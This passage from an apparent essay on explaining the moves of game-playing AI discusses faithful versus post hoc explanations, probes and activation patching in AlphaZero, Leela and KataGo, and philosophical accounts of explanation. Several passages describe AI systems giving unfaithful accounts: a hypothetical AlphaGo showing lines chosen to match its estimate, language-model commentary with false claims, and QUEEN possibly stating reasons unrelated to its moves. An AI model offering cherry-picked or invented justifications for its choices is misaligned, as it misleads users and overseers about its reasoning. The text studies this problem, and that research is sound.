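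This answers Kitcher and Salmon's objection for questions about the game, at least where somebody can work out the values. For most positions people have only a program's estimates, so the test shows what is relevant according to the program. Many facts also pass the test. A chess position with 25 pieces has 39 empty squares, so there are 25 × 39 = 975 ways to move one piece somewhere else, legally or not. Many of these moves would change D, and for each one that would, the fact that the piece stands where it does passes the test. Most of these facts would be no more useful to a player than DecodeChess's fifty. Someone still has to choose among them, and the choice depends on what the listener knows and wants to do.

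A true and relevant answer can also mislead. The player who asked why she shouldn't push the pawn learned that the push leads to stalemate. She may conclude that she should never push with her king on d6 and her pawn on e5. But if Black's king stands on f8 instead of e8, the push wins. Black's king moves to e8, the pawn advances to e7 without giving check, and Black's king has to go to f7, which lets White's king reach d7 and escort the pawn to promotion. To prevent the mistake, her teacher has to show her this position too, although she didn't ask about it.

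## The view that an explanation must report what produced the move

A teacher can correctly explain why White should move the king to e6 without knowing how any program found the move. Why a program chose the move is a different question. On another view, an answer to that question explains the choice only if it reports what produced it. Researchers call such an account faithful. A post hoc account is constructed after the choice and may or may not match what happened inside the program.

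A post hoc account can still be true of the game. Kierulf's remark about moves 15 and 29 may correctly describe what the stone at P10 achieves. But he had no access to AlphaGo's calculations, so his remark could match them only by luck.

### Lines chosen to agree

AlphaGo chooses its moves using a search and neural networks. A line from the search is a sequence of board positions that a person can play through. The value network's output is a number that depends on a huge number of training games, and nobody can trace it back to particular ones. AlphaGo could therefore show part of what produced a move, but not the most important part.

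If people demanded reasons anyway, a programmer could easily make AlphaGo look for a few lines of play that turn out the way the network's estimate suggests, and display those. The lines would be real, and they might convince a strong player. But the program would have picked them because they matched an estimate it already had, so they would reveal little about where the estimate came from.

Some invented numbers show how little. Say the search has followed 20 lines after a move, 12 of them end well for Black, and the program displays three. If it picked the three at random, they would all favour Black only about one time in five:

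(12 × 11 × 10) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.19

If it picks lines that agree with a favourable estimate, all three will favour Black, even if only three of the 20 lines ended well for Black. Someone who sees only those three can't tell how many of the others ended well.

Finding a mistake in one of the lines wouldn't help much either. Because the network's estimate didn't rest on that line, correcting the line would leave the estimate unchanged, and the program could display another line.

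A tree is easier to show than a network, although both are too long to read in full. People can cut a tree down to a small set of lines that still make sense, as with the mate in five that shrinks from over a million lines to 81, whereas a short extract from a network's arithmetic means nothing on its own. But the shortened tree still depends on the network wherever a line stops before checkmate or some other clear result, because the network has to evaluate the final position.

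The listener can also choose which lines to test, which prevents the program from selecting favourable cases. Chess players do this when the solution to a puzzle makes no sense to them. They enter the move they wanted to play and let the engine reply, until they notice, for instance, that a bishop blocks the way. In Go, answering one such question may take a whole game, because a move's value can take a hundred moves to show. The answer also tends to raise more questions.

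This is a good way to learn why an alternative fails. But the program only supplies the lines, and the player has to work out what they have in common. The lines also show her something about the game but don't explain the network's original estimate.

### What masters write afterwards

Human masters are in a similar position. A master often sees the right move within seconds because of years of games that she can't recall individually. When she annotates the game, some of the reasons she writes down guided her at the board, and others may have occurred to her only after she had chosen the move. If a reader refutes one of the later reasons, she will probably still think the move was right. She may be correct, because her judgement never depended on that reason. A master who had to play only the moves she could best justify would probably play worse.

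We can test, at least in principle, whether an explanation reports what produced a move. Suppose a player writes that she moved her rook to a file because it was open. Someone could show her nearly the same position with a pawn blocking the file. If she still wants to put the rook there, the open file wasn't what led her to the move.

A master who comments on a program's move sees only the move and the numbers on the screen, so her explanation can't report what produced the move. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) likewise describes the research on computer-written chess commentary as post hoc explanation of a single move.

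Published comments also vary in accuracy. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes training a language model on annotations from classic chess books and online forums. Of about 25,000 collected, 10,000 remained after a filter removed poor ones and any that contradicted an engine, for instance by praising a blunder. It is unclear how many of the discarded comments were false, because some were removed for poor quality instead. An engine can check what a comment says about the game, but not whether the author really moved a rook because of an open file.

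### Human concepts inside the networks

Researchers can look inside a program. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero's network contains anything like the concepts that chess players use. AlphaZero had learned entirely from its own games, so it might have developed concepts that no person would recognise. In that case, people could hardly follow a faithful explanation of its moves.

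The network processes a position in 20 stages, or layers, and each layer turns it into 16,384 numbers called activations. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on these numbers. A probe is a separate, simple formula that tries to predict the value of a human concept, such as king safety:

predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are activations, and the training procedure chooses the w's and b to fit up to 100,000 positions from human games. It also keeps most of the w's at zero, so that the probe can't do complicated calculations of its own. The researchers then tested each probe on positions it hadn't seen and scored it by

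r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an r² of 0. For Stockfish 8's total evaluation, which combines material, king safety and other terms, r² rose above 0.75 after ten layers, so the probe's typical error was less than half the error from guessing the average. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening mate, and its accuracy increased from layer to layer. This suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible moves.

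In 12 of the probe's worst errors, it rated White far higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows an exchange of queens to the end before evaluating the position, but AlphaZero's search can stop partway through, so its network has to detect that a queen is about to be captured.

Stockfish itself allows a more direct comparison, because version 14.1 came with two ways of evaluating a position. The older one, written by hand, adds up 13 scores for concepts such as material, mobility and king safety. Anyone could explain its output faithfully by listing those scores. The newer one, a neural network, immediately made Stockfish 80 Elo points stronger, which implies an expected score of about 61 percent against the old version.

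Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tried to reproduce the network's evaluations of 100,000 positions as a weighted sum of the hand-written scores. They report that the sum explains less than half of the variation, although the contributions they list for the individual scores add up to about three quarters. King safety accounts for 8.6 percent of the variation in the hand-written evaluation but 1.9 percent in the network's.

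The network takes king safety into account, but it seems to measure it differently from the hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations clearly favoured opposite sides. The hand-written one often overrated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, and the network's was more realistic. A commentator who says that Stockfish prefers White because Black's king is unsafe may therefore be right about the position, and danger to the king may well have affected the network's score. But if she relies on the hand-written score for king safety, she is describing a calculation that the network doesn't perform.

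### Changing the network to see what matters

Finding a concept with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe for danger to the king might instead be detecting whether the queens are still on the board, because kings are usually safer without them. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that accompanies it. Even if the network does represent the concept, the layers that determine the move may not use it.

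To find out whether a concept helped produce a move, a researcher has to change something and see whether the network's output changes. Changing the position often changes more than one concept at once. Suppose Black's queen stands between its king and a white rook that could take the queen. Moving the queen off the line removes the threat to it but puts the king in check. A researcher can change the network's activations instead, although this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

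Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, changed activations in Leela Zero's network to study how it processes ladders. In a ladder, the attacker threatens capture with every move, and the line of threatened stones extends diagonally until it reaches the edge and is captured. The threatened stones can escape if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in their path. Over 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the attacker's next ladder move an average probability of about 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one.

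Du then copied activations from the board with a breaker into the calculation for the board without one, a technique called activation patching. The size of the effect is

(patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is the average log probability of the ladder move. Copying a single channel, which holds one number for each point on the board, in the first five layers produced 79.9 percent of the full effect. That amounts to 1,805 numbers, and it would cut the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 percent to about 5.6 percent.

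When Du plotted some other channels, they seemed to play out the ladder move by move, but they turned out to have no causal role in the judgement. An account of how the network reads ladders based only on these plots would have been plausible but false. Even the important channel, 118, is hard to describe, because its values hardly changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder.

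*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when it plays without search. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should already matter when it chooses the knight move.

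Patching the activations on the square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect from any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, identified further parts of the network involved in this look-ahead.

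The probe shows that the network contains information about the second move, and the patching shows that the network's choice depends on it. But Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't claim that the network compares several lines, as a search would. Their puzzles were also unusually complicated, and the network may rely on look-ahead far less in quiet positions.

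Even a calculation that affects the output may not decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation ended at each successive layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, according to the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, and in 68.3 percent the network played a quiet move instead.

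The late layers seemed to favour safe play. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in one late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less, and the network then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. So it would be true to say that the network had looked ahead and found the winning line, but this wouldn't explain its move, because a faithful account also has to include whatever overruled the calculation.

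All these experiments study a network that plays without search. In a real game, the engine runs the network on thousands of positions before it moves, and with enough search Leela finds the solutions that the network alone missed. A faithful account of an ordinary engine move would have to identify which of the network's thousands of estimates determined the choice, then explain each one. Nobody has done this for any move that puzzles grandmasters.

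### Commentary by language models

A player who wants an engine's move explained in words can now ask a language model. If the model receives only the position and the move, its explanation is not based on the engine's calculation. The explanation may describe the game correctly, but it is post hoc, like a master's comment.

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, tested the accuracy of such commentary on 325 moves. They split each comment into small claims and had a language model check each one with chess software. One comment, for example, described a queen on e4 as centralised, attacking a bishop on b4 and able to invade along the e-file. Only the first claim was true. The checker's factual verdicts agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. An earlier grading method, which relied more on a language model's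 own judgement, had given a comment 4.9 out of 5 even though two of its three main claims contained errors.

Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 22.0 percent of its small claims wrong. When it could consult Stockfish and programs that list legal moves and attacks, it got 9.2 percent wrong. If errors were independent, a comment with ten claims would contain no errors about 8 percent of the time without the tools and 38 percent with them.

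The tools also made GPT-5.4 much better at recognising bad moves. Hebbar and colleagues attribute this mainly to its use of the engine's evidence rather than to a better grasp of chess. For the ideas that expert annotators considered important, the benefit varied widely:

| Language model | Expert ideas covered without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.3% | 58.3% |
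| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 60.9% |

Comments get no credit for sound ideas that the annotators left out, so the figures may somewhat understate the comments' quality. The figures also measure only what the comments get right about the game. A model with tools has access to the engine's evaluation and top lines, but it has no more information than a human reader about what produced them.

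Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, build a closer connection with QUEEN, a system that joins a language model to Leela's network so that the model can draw on activations from many of Leela's layers while it writes. They first trained the connection with questions that software could check, such as which pieces attack a square after a given series of moves. Then they showed the model up to 15,000 explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. In later rounds of training, the model analysed the positions after its best candidate moves, combined the results into an explanation of the original position, and learned to write that explanation directly. The model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess.

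QUEEN's text therefore depends on the inner workings of a strong network, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the move. Bhaskar and colleagues measure how well the system plays, how well it solves puzzles, and how coherent another language model rates its prose. A system could do well on all three while choosing moves on one basis and writing reasons on another. In an abridged example from the paper, the text names the best move and then describes the replies. Because a language model writes one word after another, the description of the replies can't have influenced the choice of move, although the calculation behind that description might have.

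Activation patching would allow a direct test. For example, a researcher could alter the activations that represent a bishop on b4 and see whether QUEEN's move and its stated reason change together. If the move changed but the reason didn't, that would be strong evidence that the reason was post hoc.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a weaker connection. One of its systems wrote most about the moves where the engine's evaluation changed most. It discussed shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 that human commentators ignore, and it skipped sacrifices and quiet winning moves. Another system wrote at length where internal features, such as those for king safety and pawn structure, changed abruptly. This ties the length of a comment to what happens inside the system, but it doesn't guarantee that the comment describes what happens there.

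### "Because it leads to a win"

During AlphaGo's match with Lee, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed explaining moves without referring to the program's inner workings. People could once explain a chess program's moves by its habits, such as moving its queen too often. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that such explanations stopped working as the programs improved, and that people can now explain a modern chess engine's move only by saying that it leads to a win.

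He compares the engine to a time machine that looks into the future and outputs a move that will in fact win. The engine doesn't work like that, and he doesn't think that the future win causes the move. His claim is about prediction. For every legal move m, a person without a computer should believe that

P(the engine plays m) = P(the time machine plays m)

If she expects X and the engine plays Y, she should conclude that she overrated X or underrated Y, not that the engine made a mistake. She should also expect a program that maximizes only its chance of winning to give up points when that makes the win safer, as AlphaGo did late in the second game. But she can't expect to know every move in advance, because then she would be as strong as the engine.

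Yudkowsky added a warning after AlphaGo lost the fourth game. He thought the loss probably showed that the program was "superhuman with bugs". His equation fails wherever someone can foresee a particular kind of mistake. A player who knows the encirclement method can predict that KataGo will often leave its ring of stones to die, whereas the time machine would save it. Without search, the Leela network tends to avoid sacrifices, which is another predictable mistake and the sort of habit that Yudkowsky thought had disappeared. But researchers needed computers to discover both weaknesses, and Yudkowsky was writing about people without computers.

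Even where the equation holds, "it leads to a win" applies to every move the program makes, so it doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose P10 over another point that also wins. It also doesn't describe how the program found the move. If a player asks why the move is good, this answer only repeats what she wanted explained. It does give her a reason to trust the move, much as an estimate of 58 percent would.

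### When the true cause is a mistake

If researchers could report exactly what produced any move, then for many of the 8,648 puzzles they would probably report that Leela's network found a winning sacrifice but that a preference for safe play in the last layers outweighed it. This would explain why the network chose the quiet move, but it would give nobody a reason to play it. In 97 percent of the puzzles where the network dropped the correct move, its own value estimate is higher after that move than after the one it chose.

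People who hold this view can accept that, because they asked only about the program, as they did with the corner move that rested on a miscount. An engineer who wants to know when the network will go wrong needs a report of what produced the move. Sandmann and colleagues used their diagnosis to correct most of the errors.

Even when a move is good, what caused the network to play it can differ from what makes it good. Leela Zero's network continues a ladder largely because channel 118 has certain values, but whether the ladder works depends on the stones in its path. A player can check by reading the ladder to the end in her head, which the network apparently doesn't do. Knowing about channel 118 would give her reason to trust the ladder only if someone had checked how often the channel's values correctly indicate whether a ladder works.

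## Whether an approximate value estimate explains

The estimate a program shows beside a move is usually a good sign of whether the move works, and it strongly influences the program's choice. But it comes from a search that stopped long before the end of the game. Whether the estimate explains anything depends partly on how the program calculates it.

### Where the search stops

The search has to combine the network's values for the positions where it stopped into one value for each possible move. Backward induction would give each position the value of the best move from it, but AlphaZero averages the values from all its visits, including visits to poor replies.

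Suppose the search has visited one of Black's moves 100 times. On 90 visits it followed White's best reply, which leaves Black with a 40 percent chance of winning, and on 10 it followed a weaker reply that leaves Black with 65 percent. The average is 42.5 percent, slightly above the 40 percent that backward induction would give. The gap shrinks as a larger share of visits goes to the best reply.

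AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Leela all decide what to examine next by a rule of the same form, which Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse. At each position the search follows the move with the largest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy gives it before any search. N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of those visits that continued with this move. The coefficient c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has hardly tried. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that in AlphaZero, c grows slowly as the search continues. Everything after Q is an exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the search visits the move. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, according to *AlphaViT* (2024).

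Take move 37's 1 in 10,000 as the prior, with c = 1, and suppose the search has made 10,000 visits to the current position without trying the move. The bonus is

1 × 0.0001 × √10,000 / (1 + 0) = 0.01

on a scale where a certain win counts as 1. Say the favourite has a prior of 0.4, an average value of 0.55 and 6,000 visits. Its bonus is about 0.007, for a total of 0.557. An untried move has no average yet, so the program assigns it a provisional one. The rare move gets its first visit only if that provisional value is at least 0.547.

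One visit halves the bonus to 0.005, and after 99 visits it is 0.0001. From then on, the search chooses the move almost entirely on its average value. That average has to stay above about 0.557 for more than 6,000 visits, even after the search has found White's best replies, until the move overtakes the favourite. Meanwhile, the favourite's bonus rises to about 0.008. So a program that plays such a move must have found high values after it thousands of times, although these values are mostly the network's estimates.

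The search doesn't always find the best move in a useful time. Orseau and Munos construct a tree 20 moves deep in which the search can stop at any step and collect a reward. The reward gets slightly smaller at each step, but a line that never stops earns the largest reward. With equal priors and c × P = 2, their formula implies at least 2²⁵⁶ visits, or about 10⁷⁷, before the search reaches that line. Checking every line in a full tree of the same depth would take about a million. The paper's own example gives an even larger number, apparently because of a logarithm error. Real games don't look like this tree, but it shows that the most visited move need not be the best one.

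### The best of thirty guesses

Picking the largest of many estimates adds an error of its own. Suppose Black has 30 moves that are all really worth 0.50, and the program's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 30 such errors is on average 2.04 standard deviations above zero, so the top move will show about

0.50 + 2.04 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60

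The top move of the 30 looks 0.10 better than it is, although none of the individual estimates is biased. With ten moves the overestimate would be 0.08, and with two it would be 0.03. A commentator who tries to say what makes the top move so much better than the other 29 is explaining a difference that arose by chance.

More search removes some of this error, because the top move gets most of the visits and its value is averaged over many positions. The errors are also rarely independent. A program that wrongly counts one of Black's groups as safe will overrate nearly all of Black's moves by a similar amount, which leaves their order unchanged. If the 30 moves share three quarters of the variance in their errors, the top move looks only about 0.05 better than it is. The program will still rank a move that rescues the group too low, because it already counts the group as safe.

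Spight compared two analyses Elf made of the same game and found signs that successive positions shared errors. He treated the deeper analysis as the better one, subtracted the median difference, and noted at each move whether the shallower analysis was too high or too low. If the errors had been random, they would have switched between too high and too low about 68 times. They switched only 50 times, and twice they stayed on the same side for at least 12 moves. Spight attributes those stretches to Elf misjudging some lasting feature of the board. He had only one game, but his explanation fits the way networks misjudge particular groups of stones.

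### When looking further ahead does harm

More search usually leads to better moves. But in the early 1980s, the computer scientists Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which backward induction over estimates produced worse choices the deeper the search went. Researchers call this game-tree pathology, or lookahead pathology.

A simple case shows how it can happen. Suppose a program judges each position at the end of its search as won or lost, and is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently. Black has 30 moves, and all of them lose. The program will report this correctly only if it judges all 30 positions correctly, which has a probability of

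0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

In the other 96 percent of cases, the program wrongly identifies a win. If several moves really win, it does much better, because it would have to misjudge all of them to miss the win.

According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that this pathology is worst when each position has many moves, when the estimate can take only a few different values, and when neighbouring positions often have unrelated results. Chess has many moves, but a player who is a rook down before her move is usually still a rook down after it. A finely graded evaluation puts nearly all the resulting positions far below zero, and an error of ordinary size won't make one of them look won. Nau and colleagues found pathology only in certain parts of chess and in some variants of the board game kalah.

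Those results concern backward induction, but AlphaZero uses averaging, so Nguyen and Ramanujan tested a related search that uses averages and visit counts but no policy. In their artificial games, every position is won or lost. When the player to move is winning, one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ. They ran the search on 500 games for each combination of settings, using 10 to 100,000 visits. With γ = 1, more search led to worse choices whatever the other settings. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and the search spread its visits widely, and with γ = 0.5 it almost never happened.

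The trouble comes from averaging. In an example with γ = 1 and two moves in every position, Black is to move and winning. After the winning move, all the positions where Black is next to move are still won for Black, compared with half after the losing move. Two half-moves later, the shares are 75 and 62.5 percent, and two half-moves after that they are about 69 and 66 percent. A search that spreads its visits evenly averages over more and more of these deeper positions, until the two moves look nearly the same, even if it evaluates every position correctly.

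Chess can be similarly unforgiving. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that γ exceeds 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled, using Stockfish's deep search in place of exact values and excluding draws. They leave open whether the effect occurs in real games. AlphaZero's policy gives some protection against it by keeping the search from spreading its visits evenly.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's moves in Go endgames with exact answers from a specialised solver. On 22 composed problems, KataGo's stronger network found a correct move 62 percent of the time without search and 77 percent with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions from perfectly played endgames, the rates were 94 and 98 percent. When Husna and Müller increased the search in steps to 102,400 visits, the success rate first rose and then began to fall.

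In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. Its estimates were high for losing moves too, so they didn't distinguish the two. In another, White could force a win, but KataGo's estimate stayed below 40 percent for every move. Husna and Müller suspect that KataGo finds some correct moves by chance. That would explain the decline without pathology in Nau's sense, since a program whose estimates don't distinguish two moves may keep switching between them however long it searches.

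### A barometer for good moves

Suppose that in the middle of a Go game, Black can either connect two groups or take a large point on the side. In this invented position, KataGo estimates that if it played both sides for the rest of the game, Black would win 62 percent of the time after connecting and 45 percent after the side move. Suppose also that connecting really is the better move.

A barometer predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure both moves the needle and helps bring the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. Similarly, the stones on the board make the connection good and also lead KataGo to output 62 percent. If a display fault changed 62 to 38, the connection would be just as good.

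The barometer is also a problem for Hempel and Oppenheim's model. If a storm followed every sharp fall in the reading, that regularity and today's reading would together entail a storm. This deduction fits their model, but few people would accept it as an explanation. "KataGo rates this move at 62 percent, and moves it rates that highly are good" fails as an explanation for the same reason, however reliable KataGo is.

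Showing the search behind the 62 percent mostly postpones the question of why the connection is good. The figure is an average over later positions, so the connection is good because it leads to positions that are good for Black. A player can then ask why those positions are good. If the answer is another estimate, she can ask again, and she is sure to get an answer that isn't an estimate only at positions where the game is over.

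How far an explanation must go depends on the listener. If every line ends with White having lost twelve stones for nothing, a club player can see for herself why that is good for Black, and the explanation doesn't need KataGo's estimates of the final positions. For a quiet move such as P10, though, the lines end in positions that puzzle her as much as the one she started from.

### Explaining by probabilities

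An explanation doesn't always have to show that something was bound to happen. Hempel later accepted statistical explanations, in which the outcome only has to be very probable. For example, penicillin explains a patient's recovery if it cures nearly everyone with her infection. Wesley Salmon dropped the demand for high probability and asked instead whether a factor changes the probability of the outcome.

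A 62 percent chance of winning is too low for Hempel's version. Salmon's looks more promising, because connecting raises Black's chance of winning to 62 percent, from 45 percent with the side move. If Black connects and wins, the connection helps explain why she won. But the player wanted to know why the move is good, and telling her that it makes winning more likely is close to repeating that it is good.

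Salmon's approach can also separate the barometer from the real cause. Storms are more frequent when the reading falls, but for someone who already knows the air pressure, the reading adds nothing:

P(storm | pressure and reading) = P(storm | pressure)

Philosophers say that atmospheric pressure screens off a barometer's reading, because once the pressure is fixed, the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm. The position likewise screens off KataGo's estimate when two people play Go without the program's help. Given the stones and the players, the estimate makes no difference to who is likely to win.

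A fact about the stones can pass this test. Suppose that, in many similar positions, Black won 60 percent of the games when the two groups were connected and 40 percent when they weren't. If nothing else about the positions accounted for the gap, this would explain statistically why connecting helps. The probabilities would be part of the explanation, but the explanatory fact would be the connection between the groups, not the program's rating of it.

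### What a pass would cost

Comparing two estimates can reveal more than either alone. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *The Cost of Passing*, measure how urgent a move is by what the player would lose if she didn't move at all. For Black, the cost is

c(s) = μ(s) − μ(s after a pass)

where μ is KataGo's estimate of Black's lead in points. For White the sign is reversed. KataGo doesn't need this figure in order to play, so the user has to enter a pass and run a second evaluation. On an empty board the cost is about 12 points. It is generally between 7 and 12 in the middle game and falls to zero when the game is over, with peaks along the way where a player threatens something.

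Suppose KataGo puts Black 2 points ahead in the invented position but 18 points behind after a pass. Passing then loses Black 2 − (−18) = 20 points, far more than usual, so Black has something urgent to do. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen interpret a large loss from passing for both players as a fight, and a large loss for only one as a threat against that player. If White would lose only the usual amount by passing around this stage of the game, Black is probably facing a threat. A reader could not infer this from the 62 percent alone.

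Egri-Nagy and Törmänen call this counterfactual reasoning, and it does answer a "what if" question. But the 20-point loss doesn't show what the threat is. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen even suggest using the figure to warn beginners of a danger they then have to find themselves, which works as an exercise only because the figure leaves out the reason.

To find the reason, a player can look at KataGo's line after the pass. Suppose that in this line White cuts between the groups and captures twelve stones. KataGo also predicts who will own each point of the board, so she can check which stones change hands. She can then say that Black must connect because White would otherwise cut and capture twelve stones. KataGo's estimates helped her find this explanation, but the explanation doesn't mention them, and she can check it by reading the moves.

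Differences between estimates can also mislead, depending on what the program is estimating. In the Go forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, KataGo's creator, imagines a player choosing between two moves in a bad position. One certainly loses by about 4 points, and the other is a gamble that occasionally wins but loses by 20 points on average. KataGo chooses the gamble, so its estimate of the average final score puts the player 20 points behind. If the player had reached this position from an even one by making a 4-point mistake, the change in the estimate would make it look like a 20-point mistake.

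Wu proposed estimating how many extra points the player would need for an even chance of winning, which here gives 4. Under the old measure, a pass on the first move seemed to lose about 20 points, because the estimate included another 6 that KataGo would lose later through risky play. The new measure should reduce that figure to about 14, twice the komi that KataGo then estimated to be fair.

### What a network would have to contain

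Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks when someone who learns a fact from a neural network also understands why it is true. He draws five conditions from existing theories of understanding:

1. There is an explanation, meaning an argument that contains something like a law, a cause, a mechanism or a unifying pattern, and nothing irrelevant.
2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central points.
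3. The person accepts it.
4. She can use it, for instance to work out what would happen if the facts were slightly different.
5. She has good reason to accept it.

His main example is weather forecasting. Programmers build the laws of fluid motion into a traditional computer simulation. A network can learn to forecast almost as well from past data, with hardly any scientific knowledge built in. Its users know it turns today's measurements into tomorrow's but can't tell whether it uses anything like a law to do so. If it forecasts a thunderstorm, they have good reason to expect one but no explanation they could accept or use.

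KataGo resembles both kinds of forecaster. Its search follows the rules of Go exactly, as the simulation follows the laws of motion, but the values at the ends of its lines come from a network that nobody can interpret. A player who knows only that the connection gets 62 percent has good reason to believe it is the right move, but she can't say whether it would still be right without White's cutting stone. She could remove the stone and run KataGo again, but Beisbart would credit that ability to her and the computer together, not to her alone. A player who has read out the capture of the twelve stones meets all five conditions. She can work out for herself that the connection would be less urgent without the cutting stone.

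The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more optimistic. According to Beisbart, she argued in 2022 that a model can help people understand the world without being simple or transparent. She worries more about "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models.

Go should be a favourable case for Sullivan. KataGo's results against people are strong evidence that its estimates track which moves are good, and in some endgames a solver can measure how closely. The estimates track good moves only weakly in the hardest endgame problems and in positions with the large rings of stones that adversaries exploit, but there is little reason to doubt them for an ordinary connecting move in the middle game.

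Beisbart replies that even a strong link doesn't show that the network contains an explanation. KataGo could be right about every connection it evaluated, and a player who trusted it would still know nothing about the twelve stones. Beisbart seems right about a single estimate. Sullivan's optimism is easier to defend when someone queries the program many times, and Beisbart agrees that people can find relevant causes this way. He discusses a climate study by Knüsel and Baumberger in which a model reproduced the observed global warming only when its input included human influences. That suggests people caused at least part of the warming, though it doesn't show how.

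Estimating how much a player loses by passing uses the same method, as does testing the effect of removing White's cutting stone. Both depend on KataGo evaluating the altered position correctly. The alteration must also change only the factor being tested, which is hard to arrange in Go. If the cutting stone also helps a nearby white group survive, removing it weakens that group too, so the estimate may change for reasons unrelated to the cut.

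### Why it was chosen and why it is good

The value estimate helps cause the program's choice. If AlphaGo's search had found lower values after P10, Q would have been lower, the move would have received fewer visits, and AlphaGo would probably have played elsewhere. In Wu's example, KataGo gambles because the gamble has some chance of winning and the quiet move has almost none. This is a true explanation of the choice, even if both moves lose against perfect play.

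An explanation that cites an approximate value estimate still has to cite the right numbers. Suppose that when time runs out, another move has an average of 64 percent from 12 visits, while the connection has 62 percent from 8,000. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen warn that an estimate based on only a few visits can't be trusted, however promising it looks. A program that plays its most visited move will connect, so it would be false to say that it connected because that move had the highest estimate. The search visited the connection most often because of that move's prior and the values found along the way.

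KataGo's estimates of later positions can also affect how good a move is, if a good move is one that does well when KataGo plays the rest of the game, because those estimates determine how it follows the move up. The connection helps little if KataGo will misjudge the same group ten moves later and let it die. The 62 on the screen has no such effect, since KataGo would play the rest of the game the same way if somebody changed it to any other number.

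## What experiments show about who comes to understand

A player who understands that Black must connect because White would otherwise cut and capture twelve stones should be able to use that reason in other games without KataGo. When two of her own groups have a similar gap between them, she should check whether her opponent can cut them apart.

### With the computer switched off

Several easier achievements can be mistaken for understanding a move. A player may agree that KataGo's move is best because of its record, even if she knows nothing about the position. She may feel that the move makes sense, but people often find an answer obvious once they have seen it, and following a line on a screen is far easier than finding it. She may even play the move in her next game because the same opening comes up and she remembers it.

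Testing pupils on new positions distinguishes these achievements from understanding, provided that the lesson doesn't apply to all of the positions. Suppose a teacher explains the connection and then sets ten new positions. A pupil who has learned only "connect" gets all ten right if Black should connect in every one, but only five right if connecting is a mistake in half of them.

An experiment also has to show that the explanation did the teaching. People improve with practice, and one set of problems may be easier than another. The useful quantity is therefore

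effect = (after − before, with the explanation) − (after − before, without it)

where the scores are for positions the players haven't seen.

Even a large effect doesn't show that the players can say why a move is good, because they may recognise good moves by feel. A teacher can test this by also asking them what change to the position would make the move wrong.

### Ideas taken from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

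The method compares lines of play. From each position, Schut and colleagues took the line that AlphaZero's search liked best and some worse lines that it had also examined. They recorded the network's activations at every step of each line and looked for a set of weights, v, such that

v · z(best line, step t) > v · z(worse line, step t)

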